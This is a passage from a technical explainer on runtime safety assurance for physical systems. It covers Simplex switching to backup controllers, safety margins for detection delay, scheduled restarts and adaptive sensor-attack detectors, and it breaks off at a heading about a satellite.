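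Maderbacher and colleagues leave the extra analysis until after a switch. If the untrusted controller proposes a command that would take the system outside the known recoverable states, the backup takes over. The software then checks whether the backup could have handled the states the command would have led to. If so, it adds them to the recoverable set and doesn't intervene next time. If not, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the known set, and adds any it finds to the backup.

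### Checking a stored plan instead

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup. The decision module always stores a plan, a list of commands it has already checked. The system stays safe if it carries out these commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. A car's plan might end with the car parked at the side of the road, and a group of aircraft might end up flying in circles that don't cross.

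At every step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and an unverified backup planner proposes a complete plan that starts with that command. The module simulates the new plan and, if it is safe, stores it in place of the old one. If the new plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module keeps the old plan. The system then carries out the next command from the stored plan.

The safety proof is again an induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and at each step the module either replaces it with another safe plan or uses one command from it, leaving a plan that is still safe. Both the controller and the planner can therefore be wrong without causing harm. A module could also guarantee safety by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove that the untrusted controller is never overruled if its commands are all recoverable, the planner finds a safe plan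 whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

In one simulation of the design, robots started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side. With seven robots, the planner produced an unsafe plan at step 11, and the module rejected it and steered the robots to safety with the stored plan. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten proposals, but every robot still reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

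The second study used simulated F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup planner used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, which Mehmood and colleagues applied to larger groups. The module required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
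| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks kept them safe without help but sent them on much wider detours than necessary. Black-box Simplex intervened only as much as the separation rule required.

The method can also need a lot of computing. In the simulations, the flight model ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop, and the module made a new decision every two seconds. At that speed, the laptop could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft in each two-second step, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If the module ran out of time, the stored plan would safely continue, but the untrusted controller would rarely fly the aircraft. The method also needs an accurate model of the system, as Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge.

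### Choosing the period and switching back

The decision period affects how much freedom the untrusted controller has. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for safe robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a module with decision period Δ switches to the backup if any possible commands could take the robot out of the recoverable states within 2Δ. The module looks two periods ahead because the next check may be Δ away, and the backup may not run for up to another Δ after that. This ensures that the backup runs at least once before the robot can leave the recoverable states.

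The module returns control to the untrusted controller when the robot enters a "safer" region, which the programmer chooses. From anywhere in this region, no commands can make the robot unrecoverable within 2Δ, so the untrusted controller can safely run again. The backup must also be able to bring the robot into the region eventually, or control would never return.

A long period moves the switching boundary further from the obstacles and puts the slow backup in charge of more of the space. With a short period and a large safer region, the untrusted controller is in charge more often, but control may switch back and forth between the two controllers. Desai and colleagues leave the choice to the programmer, and their own drone used different settings for obstacles and for the battery. For obstacles, the switching boundary was the same in both directions. For the battery, the backup took over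 to land the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and the untrusted controller got control back only when the charge was above 85%.

On a test circuit, the drone took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 seconds with switching. The untrusted controller alone sometimes hit obstacles. Desai and colleagues then ran 104 hours of simulated flight. The untrusted controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and a backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash the module had switched as designed, but the computer's operating system ran the backup later than the proof allowed, too late for the drone to recover. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would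 prevent these crashes.

The simplest rule for switching back returns control to the main controller as soon as the switching test passes again. Hobbs and colleagues call this unlatched switching and note that frequent changes between controllers can wear out machinery and feel abrupt to passengers. A latched system stays with the backup until a separate release condition is met, such as a set time passing or a person approving the switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum time on the backup, long enough for the system to become stable. Black-box Simplex returns control whenever a new plan passes its check, which is safe because the old plan remains available until then.

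### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre started now, and it takes over when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

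Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor called over the radio three times, but the student couldn't respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system used the aircraft's predicted path to decide when to take over, so it didn't need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

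The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its *Auto GCAS* page. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These totals count only rescues, not needless activations or crashes the system failed to prevent. Controlled flight into the ground, which the system is designed to prevent, accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

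A fighter pilot often has good reason to fly fast and low, and an unwanted pull-up could ruin a mission. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues say this order, though it looks odd for a safety system, was critical to the system's acceptance. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

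To find out how late the system could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The designers measured how much time was left before a recovery would scrape the ground. They chose 1.5 seconds as the threshold. An activation with less time left than that doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The student's dive averaged more than 900 feet per second, and at that rate 1.5 seconds is at least 1,350 feet of altitude.

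The margin must be large enough to keep the aircraft safe but small enough for pilots to tolerate. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off, leaving them with no protection.

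## How large must the margin be when detection is slow?

The margin has to cover the distance a system travels before its fallback takes effect, plus the distance the fallback needs to do its job. For a vehicle moving at speed v towards an edge, the margin is

v × (detection delay + response lag) + v² / (2a)

where a is the deceleration the brakes really achieve and the last term is the braking distance.

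Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards the edge of a loading dock when a fault begins, and only an alarm will make it stop. With one false alarm an hour, its monitor takes 2.1 seconds on average to detect the fault, and the robot covers 4.2 metres in that time. The brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage, which adds 0.4 metres. They slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs another 2 metres to stop, for a total of 6.6 metres.

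That covers only the mean delay. To stop in time in 99% of cases, the designer has to allow for a delay of 5.1 seconds, and the margin grows to about 12.6 metres. The robot covers more than 10 of those metres before the alarm.

### Slowing down or listening harder

A designer who can't spare 12.6 metres can slow the robot down or make the monitor more sensitive.

| Speed | False alarms | Margin at mean delay | Margin at 99th percentile |
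|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | One an hour | 6.6 m | 12.6 m |
| 2 m/s | One a minute | 5.0 m | 9.8 m |
| 1 m/s | One an hour | 2.8 m | 5.8 m |
| 1 m/s | One a minute | 2.0 m | 4.4 m |

Halving the speed saves far more distance than accepting sixty times as many false alarms. At half speed, the robot travels half as far during the detection delay and the lag, and a quarter as far while braking, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A more sensitive monitor shortens only the detection delay, which depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm rate. Even with no detection delay, the robot would need 2.4 metres at full speed. For the robot to need only 2.8 metres at that speed, the monitor would have to detect the fault within two readings. By the formula for the mean delay, it would then raise several false alarms a second.

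This saving depends on the fault showing as clearly at the lower speed. If the wheel slips by a fixed fraction of its speed while the noise stays the same, halving the speed also halves the shift in the readings. The mean delay then rises to 8.4 seconds, and the robot needs 9.1 metres, more than it needed at full speed. A designer should find out how the evidence varies with speed before relying on the saving.

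### When the fault can make things worse

The 6.6-metre margin also depends on the robot keeping a constant speed. A software fault might make it accelerate instead, say by 1 metre per second every second. By the time the brakes engage, 2.3 seconds after onset, the robot has travelled 7.2 metres and reached 4.3 metres per second, and it needs another 9.2 metres to stop. The margin must then be about 16.5 metres. A speed limiter that the faulty software can't override would bring the required margin back to 6.6 metres.

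The general rule is to shrink the set of recoverable states by

largest rate of change of the state × time from onset until the fallback takes effect

and to keep the system inside what remains. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this as a common way to build a Simplex switching condition. There the time is a single control step, as in the one-period switching test. When the system has to wait for statistical evidence, the time may be dozens of steps.

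Over such a long time, it matters whether the margin is based on the largest rate at which the robot's slack shrinks. Slack is the distance to the edge minus the robot's current braking distance. When the fault begins, it shrinks by 4 metres per second, half from the robot's motion and half from its growing braking distance. By the end, it shrinks by 8.6 metres per second. A designer who used the initial rate for all 2.3 seconds would set a margin of 11.2 metres, and the robot would go over the edge. Using the final rate gives 21.8 metres, which is safe but about 5 metres more than the robot needs. Calculating the worst path exactly avoids this excess but takes more computation.

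A stronger fallback also reduces the margin needed. Mehmood and colleagues design their backup to move the system towards safer states as quickly as possible, which lets the main controller run for longer.

### A person walking towards a machine

Factory engineers have a standard way to turn reaction time into distance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard known as ISO 13855, covers the placing of safeguards such as light curtains, which stop a machine when somebody breaks a beam. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page from a maker of safety equipment, gives the main formula:

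S = K × T + D + Z

S is the smallest allowed distance between the light curtain and the danger. K is the person's speed, which the standard fixes at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. T is the overall response time, from the moment the sensor triggers until the machine is safe. D is how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before it triggers (Pilz writes it D_DS), and Z adds distance for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. If a machine takes half a second to stop, somebody walking towards it covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain must be at least that far away, plus D and Z. The standard does not account for people who run, jump or fall towards the machine.

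There is no separate braking distance because the machine stays where it is, and the time it takes to stop is part of T. For machines that move about, the 2024 edition adds the machine's own travel. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use a formula for a robot arm and a person who approach each other:

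v·t + w·(t + v/a) + v² / (2a) + C

Here v is the robot's speed, w is the person's walking speed, t is the reaction time, and C is an allowance for measurement error and late detection. The person keeps walking while the robot brakes, so w also multiplies the braking time v/a.

If the warehouse robot were approaching a person walking towards it instead of the edge of the loading dock, this formula would give a margin of 13.5 metres at the mean detection delay, before adding C. Halving the robot's speed would still leave a margin of 8.1 metres, because the person would keep walking at the same speed.

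Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, break down the response time for a walking humanoid behind a light curtain. The curtain detects a person in 11 milliseconds. Electronics and wireless messages usually take up to about 110 milliseconds more, and the robot then needs between 0.3 and 1 second to come to a balanced stop, depending partly on whether it is mid-step. They estimate a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. A person walks 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the whole 3 by 1.5 metre workspace.

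Even that figure looks slightly low. It includes 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, but by default the system can go up to 192 milliseconds without a message before it stops the robot. With the longer delay, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. When Ding and colleagues deliberately cut the connection, the robot took up to 1.3 seconds to stop.

Detection accounts for about 1% of the humanoid's response time, because a single broken beam triggers the curtain. For a monitor that detects misspecification, detection takes up most of the response time, so the standard's rule for measuring T is risky to borrow. Pilz says that engineers who measure T should use the highest of ten measurements. That's reasonable for brakes, which take roughly the same time on every stop. But the warehouse robot's detection delay is random, and the highest of ten measured delays would be below the delay's 99th percentile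 about 90% of the time.

### One car following another

On a road, the obstacle ahead may also be moving away. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their smallest safe distance behind another car in the same lane is

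v_r·ρ + ½·g·ρ² + (v_r + g·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. The response time ρ runs from the moment the front car starts braking until the rear car does, so it includes both detection delay and response lag. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to g, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max.

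The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, calculated as for the accelerating robot. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that the rear car may do anything during the response time, so the formula has to assume full acceleration. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, one behind the other. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates by at most 3 metres per second squared and brakes by at least 5, and the front car brakes by at most 8. The safe distance between them is about 32 metres. If the rear car also needed 2.1 seconds to gather evidence before responding, as the warehouse robot does, the safe distance would be 114 metres.

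Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small never hits the car in front. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the assumed maximum, and the rear car can't know how good the other car's brakes are. Setting b_max very high is safe but makes the rear car extremely defensive. In the limit, it has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which means a gap of 57 metres in the example. They say normal traffic couldn't flow under those conditions. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

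Responsibility-Sensitive Safety recalculates the required distance as the cars change speed, whereas engineers fix a light curtain's distance when they install it. Both guarantees hold only if the response time used to calculate the distance is an upper limit, so a monitor's mean delay is not enough.

### Restarting on a schedule

Some designs get an upper limit another way, by restarting the control software at set times whether or not anything is wrong. A software fault or an intruder can then act only until the next restart.

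Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, built a system of this kind to protect machinery from hackers. At each restart the computer loads a clean copy of its software from read-only memory and keeps its network connections off for a while. A trusted safety controller runs the machinery during this time, and the software works out how long it can safely wait before the next restart. The chosen time must meet three conditions:

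1. The machinery stays safe until the next restart is complete, whatever commands an attacker gives.
2. The safety controller can then take over without breaking a safety limit.
3. The safety controller brings the machinery into a recoverable state within a fixed time.

The software passes the chosen time to a separate hardware timer and then reconnects to the network. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an attacker who gets in later can't postpone the restart. If no time meets the conditions, the safety controller stays in control and moves the machinery further from danger until one does.

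If a system restarts regularly, the margin depends on the longest time between restarts instead of the detection delay. Suppose the warehouse robot restarts every 2 seconds, takes 0.4 seconds to reboot and has a safety controller that brakes near the edge. A software fault that leaves the speed unchanged can then act for at most 2.6 seconds, including the brakes' lag, so the margin must be 7.2 metres. This covers every case, while a margin that relies on the alarm must be 12.6 metres to cover 99% of them.

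A restart doesn't repair a worn wheel, and Abdi and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are correct. A restart also doesn't fix an error in the model of the machinery, because the clean copy of the software contains the same model. As with Simplex, the guarantee holds whatever mistakes the main controller makes, but it doesn't cover errors in that model.

The faster a system can get into danger, the more often it must restart. Abdi and colleagues calculated a longest safe wait of 1.23 seconds for a small laboratory helicopter and 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) for a warehouse heating and cooling system. The main controller would be available 99.9% of the time in the warehouse but only 64.3% on the helicopter.

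When the safe wait is too short to be practical, they suggest restarting at longer, fixed intervals. This often makes a successful attack less likely, but gives no guarantee. It can also backfire if attacks tend to succeed soon after start-up, because every restart gives the attacker another good opportunity.

Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, compare scheduled restarts with BFT++, a design that runs several differently built copies of the controller. An attack that works on one copy should crash another, and the crash triggers a recovery. In the worst case they report, the crash takes two control cycles and the recovery two more, so the machinery has to tolerate only four cycles of disruption. Scheduled restarts may leave a corrupted controller running for the whole time between restarts.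 But BFT++ relies on the crash as its alarm, so it has no protection against an attack that crashes none of the copies.

The system in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) also restarts only after detecting a fault, in this case when a safety-critical program fails to finish on time. Its timer detects frozen or crashed software but not wrong commands that arrive on time, so a Simplex switch handles those.

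### What the margin costs

A margin costs speed first. If the warehouse robot must be able to stop within d metres after a total delay of t seconds, its highest safe speed is

a × ( √(t² + 2d/a) − t )

With the 99th-percentile delay, t is 5.3 seconds. The robot may then travel at up to 0.87 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the edge. At 1 metre the limit is 0.19 metres per second, so it can still work beside the dock, but very slowly.

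Bajrami and colleagues found that a robot can be more productive with a narrower protective zone than with the widest one. A narrower zone forces the robot to move more slowly, but fewer people walk through it, so the robot stops and restarts less often. They recorded where people walked around two working robot cells and replayed the recordings against several possible zones, all of which met the safety formula. In one cell, they could cut the protective distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing the full data.

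Fast, unstable machines need much larger margins. *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2018) applies scheduled restarts to a simulated four-rotor drone. The design allows 0.37 seconds of possibly hostile control at a time, including the 0.1 seconds needed to reload the software. Even that required starting each of these periods very close to a steady hover and cutting the torque available for tilting the drone to about a fifteenth of its normal limit whenever an attacker might be in control. The same torque limit applies to the legitimate controller, so it can't manoeuvre nearly as sharply as the hardware would allow.

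For some systems no margin is large enough. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) studies controllers that must keep a machine safe through a restart, during which its motors hold their last command. The longer the restart takes, the fewer states are safe to restart from. If the machine is unstable enough, no state is safe to restart from, and no controller can guarantee safety. Running the safety controller on a separate computer removes this limit, because that computer keeps running while the main one restarts.

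The warehouse robot could creep along or stay away from the dock, but a car on a busy motorway can do neither. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with others on every side can't rule out a collision whatever it does, and that a rule against ever being in that position would prevent it from driving at all. Their guarantee therefore assumes that other drivers behave reasonably. ISO's standard for machines is stricter and requires engineers to change the design if there isn't room for the required distance.

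## Can the alarm become more sensitive as danger nears?

Yes, a monitor can require strong evidence while the system is far from danger and weaker evidence as it gets closer. Such a monitor raises more false alarms near danger but may raise far fewer over a whole day. This doesn't help if the system is always close to danger or if its faults barely show in the readings.

Suppose the warehouse robot is approaching the loading dock at 2 metres per second. It needs 2.4 metres to engage its brakes and stop, and the monitor can use the rest of the distance to gather evidence. Each row of the table gives a distance at which a fault might begin and the highest threshold at which the robot would still stop in time in 99% of cases.

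| Distance to edge at onset | Time for detection | Threshold | False alarms at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 m | 6.0 s | 13.7 nats | One a day |
| 12.6 m | 5.1 s | 10.5 nats | One an hour |
| 9.8 m | 3.7 s | 6.4 nats | One a minute |
| 6.7 m | 2.1 s | 2.3 nats | One a second |

A single threshold that gives protection from 9.8 metres outwards raises a false alarm every minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. If the monitor uses that threshold only near the dock, where the robot spends 24 minutes of the shift, and the one-a-day setting everywhere else, it raises about 24. This doesn't help a robot that works beside the dock for the whole shift, which would still get 480.

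### Detection deadlines

Much of the research on this idea concerns sensor attacks, in which an attacker feeds false readings to a controller. *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Akowuah and Kong, 2021) sets a detection deadline, the time by which the detector must raise the alarm, and recalculates it as the situation changes. For example, a car with a false speed reading has less time if the nearest obstacle is 50 metres away than if it is 200.

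Their detector uses a neural network to predict each sensor reading. The difference between the prediction and the actual reading is called the residual. The detector keeps a running total similar to CUSUM:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − λ )

Here r is the residual and λ is an amount that the detector subtracts at every step. A smaller λ lets the total climb faster, which causes earlier alarms but also more false alarms. The software sets the deadline by finding the fastest change in each sensor's recorded data and calculating how soon a change at that rate could make the system unsafe. It then looks up a value of λ that should keep the delay within that deadline.

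Akowuah and Kong tested the detector on about two and a half hours of recorded driving with simulated attacks added. When the attacker replayed old readings, increasing λ from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the delay from 0.42 to 4.63 seconds. But the right setting depends on the attack. With a deadline of 1 second, a λ of 0.7 is just low enough to catch an attacker who adds a fixed amount to the readings, while an attacker who delays the readings goes undetected for 2.2 seconds even with λ at 0.2. The recorded data may also not include the fastest change the car can make, in which case the deadline is too late.

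*Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calculates the deadline from a model of the system. It starts from the last trusted state estimate and computes every state the system could reach under any possible command and any disturbance within known limits. The deadline is the last step before one of those states is unsafe.

The detector averages the residuals over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a fixed threshold. It sets the window length equal to the deadline. A shorter window produces quicker alarms but also more false ones, because an average over fewer steps is noisier. When the window shrinks, the detector rechecks older readings that would otherwise drop out before it had finished checking them.

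Zhang and colleagues simulated five systems under three kinds of attack, running each combination 100 times. Their detector met every deadline in 11 of the 15 combinations, whereas a detector with a fixed window missed between 34 and 100 deadlines in every combination. But their detector raised more false alarms in 13 of the 15. With a constant bias on a turning vehicle's sensor, it raised too many false alarms in 71 runs, compared with 5 for the fixed window.

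Even when the detection window is as short as the deadline, an alarm may not come in time, because the residuals also have to be large enough to trigger it. When the attacker delayed the turning vehicle's readings, the adaptive detector missed 76 of 100 deadlines. Zhang and colleagues attribute their detector's misses to attacks that have a negligible effect on the system.

In another test, an attack added 2.5 metres per second to the speed reading of a small car travelling at 4 metres per second. The adaptive detector raised an alarm at the first step after the attack began. A detector with a fixed window of 30 steps raised an alarm only after the car's speed had left the safe range.

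In *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong (2023) also adjust the window, but they set the deadline at the time when the forecast sensor readings first become unsafe. They acknowledge that errors in the deadline can lead to wrong decisions. The forecast describes the likely path, but a fault may take the system along a worse one. The forecast also relies on readings that an attacker may already have changed.

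### Why the deadline must come earlier

All three of these detectors calculate the time-to-harm, which is the time until the system could become unsafe. The calculation leaves no time for the fallback to work.

Suppose the driverless vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a barrier 120 metres away and can accelerate by up to 3 metres per second every second. Zhang and colleagues' method assumes the worst possible commands, in this case full acceleration, and gives a deadline of about 4.5 seconds. If the vehicle does accelerate fully, the alarm has to come within about 1.65 seconds for the brakes to prevent a crash.

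Xu and colleagues use the recovery deadline instead. Their detector is meant to keep the system recoverable for at least the next K steps, where the designer chooses K. To avoid false alarms, it sets the highest threshold that meets this goal.

### How the recovery-guaranteed detector works

At each step, a model predicts the sensor readings from the previous readings and the last command. The detector adds up the sizes of the residuals over its window and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the current threshold.

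To adjust that threshold, the detector must determine whether the system is recoverable. Because it can't rely on the readings to show the system's state, it calculates a range of states that must include the true one. The absence of an alarm helps limit this range, because an attacker can hide only so much error in the readings without triggering one, and a lower threshold reduces that amount. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses the same principle to calculate how long a system can remain safe under an attack that never triggers the alarm.

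The range grows over time because each estimate builds on the previous one. Every few steps, a slower calculation replaces it with a narrower one, based on the explanation of recent readings that involves the fewest corrupted sensors.

For each of the next K steps, the detector then works out all the states the system could be in and looks for a sequence of commands that would bring it safely back to a target region from any of them. A fast approximate search keeps the calculation within one control step. The search may miss a sequence that would work, which makes the detector more sensitive than necessary.

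If the system is recoverable for fewer than K steps, the detector lowers its threshold. This narrows the range of possible states, which may be enough to make all K steps recoverable again. If the recent residuals already exceed the new threshold, the alarm sounds immediately. If the system is recoverable for more than K steps, the detector raises the threshold.

In a simplified example, the driverless vehicle travels at a steady 20 metres per second, its distance sensor may be wrong, and K is 3 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The vehicle needs 50 metres to stop and travels 6 metres in three steps, so its true distance from the barrier must be at least 56 metres. If the sensor reads 100 metres, the detector can tolerate a hidden error of up to 44 metres, and a high threshold is good enough. At a reading of 60 metres, it can tolerate only 4 metres. At 56 metres it can't tolerate any error, so it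 has to raise the alarm however normal the readings look, as a Simplex switch would.

Designers can also make the controller more cautious near danger instead of making the alarm more sensitive. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes a controller that prioritizes performance when the system is far from the safety limit and recovery as it gets closer. The controller was tested in simulation against an attack on a quadrotor's motor, and the paper leaves attacks on sensors to future work.

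### What the tests found

Xu and colleagues simulated a line of vehicles driving together, a car keeping to its lane and an aircraft controlling its pitch. The attacker added a bias to the readings, delayed them or replayed old ones. They ran each of the nine combinations 100 times, with K set to 3 steps, or 0.12 seconds. Their comparison included a fixed-window detector and a CUSUM detector, both of which they had tuned.

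The table gives the range of results across the three attacks. "Lost windows" counts the cases in which, just before the alarm, the system no longer had three recoverable steps ahead of it. The false-positive rates have no stated unit but are presumably percentages.

| Simulation | Measure | Xu and colleagues | Fixed window | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of vehicles | Lost windows | 0 | 59–82 | 37–77 |
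| Line of vehicles | False positives | 1.20–1.31 | 4.80–7.20 | 2.63–4.42 |
| Lane keeping | Lost windows | 0 | 72–80 | 54–63 |
| Lane keeping | False positives | 6.80–8.30 | 12.6–17.2 | 8.59–16.1 |
| Aircraft pitch | Lost windows | 0 | 69–95 | 66–73 |
| Aircraft pitch | False positives | 3.28–6.13 | 3.55–5.12 | 4.10–5.47 |

The zeros are less surprising given that the new detector is designed to preserve those three steps, while the other two detectors have no information about recoverability. A lost window means that recovery was no longer guaranteed, but a crash didn't necessarily follow.

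The false positives are more informative, because a detector could avoid lost windows by raising alarms all the time. The new detector had the lowest false-positive rate in seven of the nine combinations. It can be very sensitive when recovery is at risk and still raise few false alarms overall, because it is much less sensitive the rest of the time. The two exceptions were aircraft tests. With a bias attack, its rate was 5.60, against 3.55 for the fixed window and 4.10 for CUSUM. With a delay attack, it was 6.13, against 5.12 for the fixed window and 4.15 for CUSUM.

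Xu and colleagues also tested two detectors on a small four-wheeled vehicle driving around a circular track at 0.3 metres per second. In each test, they added a bias to the vehicle's motion sensor at the same place on the track. The recovery-guaranteed detector raised the alarm early enough for the vehicle to return safely to the middle of the track. The fixed-window detector raised it while the vehicle was still on the track but after the recovery deadline, and the vehicle hit an obstacle. This was a single demonstration, so it gives little evidence of how often the recovery-guaranteed detector would succeed.

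### When the guarantee fails

As with Simplex, the guarantee depends on a correct model of the system, which here must also be linear, and on fixed limits on the noise. It also assumes that the sensors measure every part of the state and that the attacker can change only sensor readings.

The recoverability check also seems to have a gap. To find out how long a recovery may take, the software calculates how long the system would stay safe if every recovery command were zero. This doesn't show that the system would stay safe on the way back under the actual commands of the recovery controller, which has to find a safe path itself.

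Noise can make the method impractical even when its assumptions hold. In the simulated line of vehicles, the false-positive rate was zero with the lowest noise and the largest target region. With four times as much noise and a target region half as wide, it rose to 53.1. More noise widens the range of possible states, and a smaller target is harder to reach from all of them, so the detector has to keep its threshold low.

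For machines without a simple model, engineers can train a monitor to estimate recoverability. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) tests this on a simulated walking robot. When the robot used a degraded walking policy and wasn't pushed, the monitor and its balancing fallback reduced falls from 35% to 11%, but the monitor triggered in 93% of cases. Under the strongest pushes, its confident predictions came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. That could leave time to soften the fall, but it doesn't show that the robot could still have stayed on its feet, because the 0.58 seconds are measured to the impact, not to the recovery deadline.

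### A moving threshold adds no evidence

Changing the threshold changes where and when false alarms occur, but it adds no evidence to the readings. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the danger depends on the time of day. An attacker who knows the operator's settings tampers with pressure sensors in a water network and does more damage when demand is high.

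With a fixed threshold, the operator's best choice is a detection delay of 6 hours, and the worst attack does 99 units of damage. A threshold that changes during the day allows a delay of 23 hours until late morning, 1 hour in the early afternoon and 3 hours in the evening. The worst attack then does 39 units of damage. The operator's total loss, including false alarms and threshold changes, falls from 181.86 to 138.88.

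Both policies use the same trade-off between delay and false alarms, and each produces about 10 false alarms a day, judging by the published losses. The operator does better because more of those false alarms happen when an attack would be most harmful.

If the deadline is too close, even a very low threshold misses many faults. With two readings to catch a fault like the robot's, Tajer and Heydari's test succeeds 19% of the time when false alarms are limited to one per 100 readings. Relaxing the limit to one per 20 readings, which for the robot would mean a false alarm every two seconds, raises the success rate to only about 46%.

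A designer who needs better detection near danger therefore has to get more evidence, either by using better sensors or by slowing down to gain time. Slowing the robot to 1 metre per second gives its monitor 6 seconds instead of 2.1 to detect a fault that begins 6.7 metres from the dock. That is enough time to use the setting that gives one false alarm a day instead of one a second, provided the fault shows as clearly at the lower speed.

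## What if the fallback relies on the models that were just refuted?

The fallback may still work, but its guarantee no longer applies. Engineers usually calculate the recoverable states, from which the fallback can prevent harm, using the same models as the rest of the system. A misspecification alarm means that none of those models fits, so the calculation may be wrong too.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards the edge of the loading dock at 2 metres per second. In every model it uses, the floor is clean and the brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so it can stop in 0.5 metres. The real floor is dusty, and the brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres. The brakes' lag adds 0.4 metres to both figures. At any distance between 0.5 and 2 metres, a Simplex switch would classify the robot as recoverable when it isn't. If the brakes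 engage at 0.5 metres, the robot goes over the edge at 1.7 metres per second, only 0.3 metres per second slower than if it had never braked.

The alarm may not come in time to correct this mistake. As with the vehicle on the icy hill, the robot may get its first evidence of low grip only when it brakes hard. If it first brakes hard during the emergency stop, the fallback is already failing when that evidence arrives.

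After an alarm, the proof of recoverability no longer gives any reason to expect the fallback to work. The fallback may still work, because the models may be wrong about something that doesn't affect braking, such as how long the warehouse lift takes to arrive.

Like Simplex, the three methods reviewed in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) have this problem because they have to predict what a backup would do. They all certify safety by showing that the system could switch to the backup and reach a set of states where it can stay safe.

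### A satellite whose fallback made things worse

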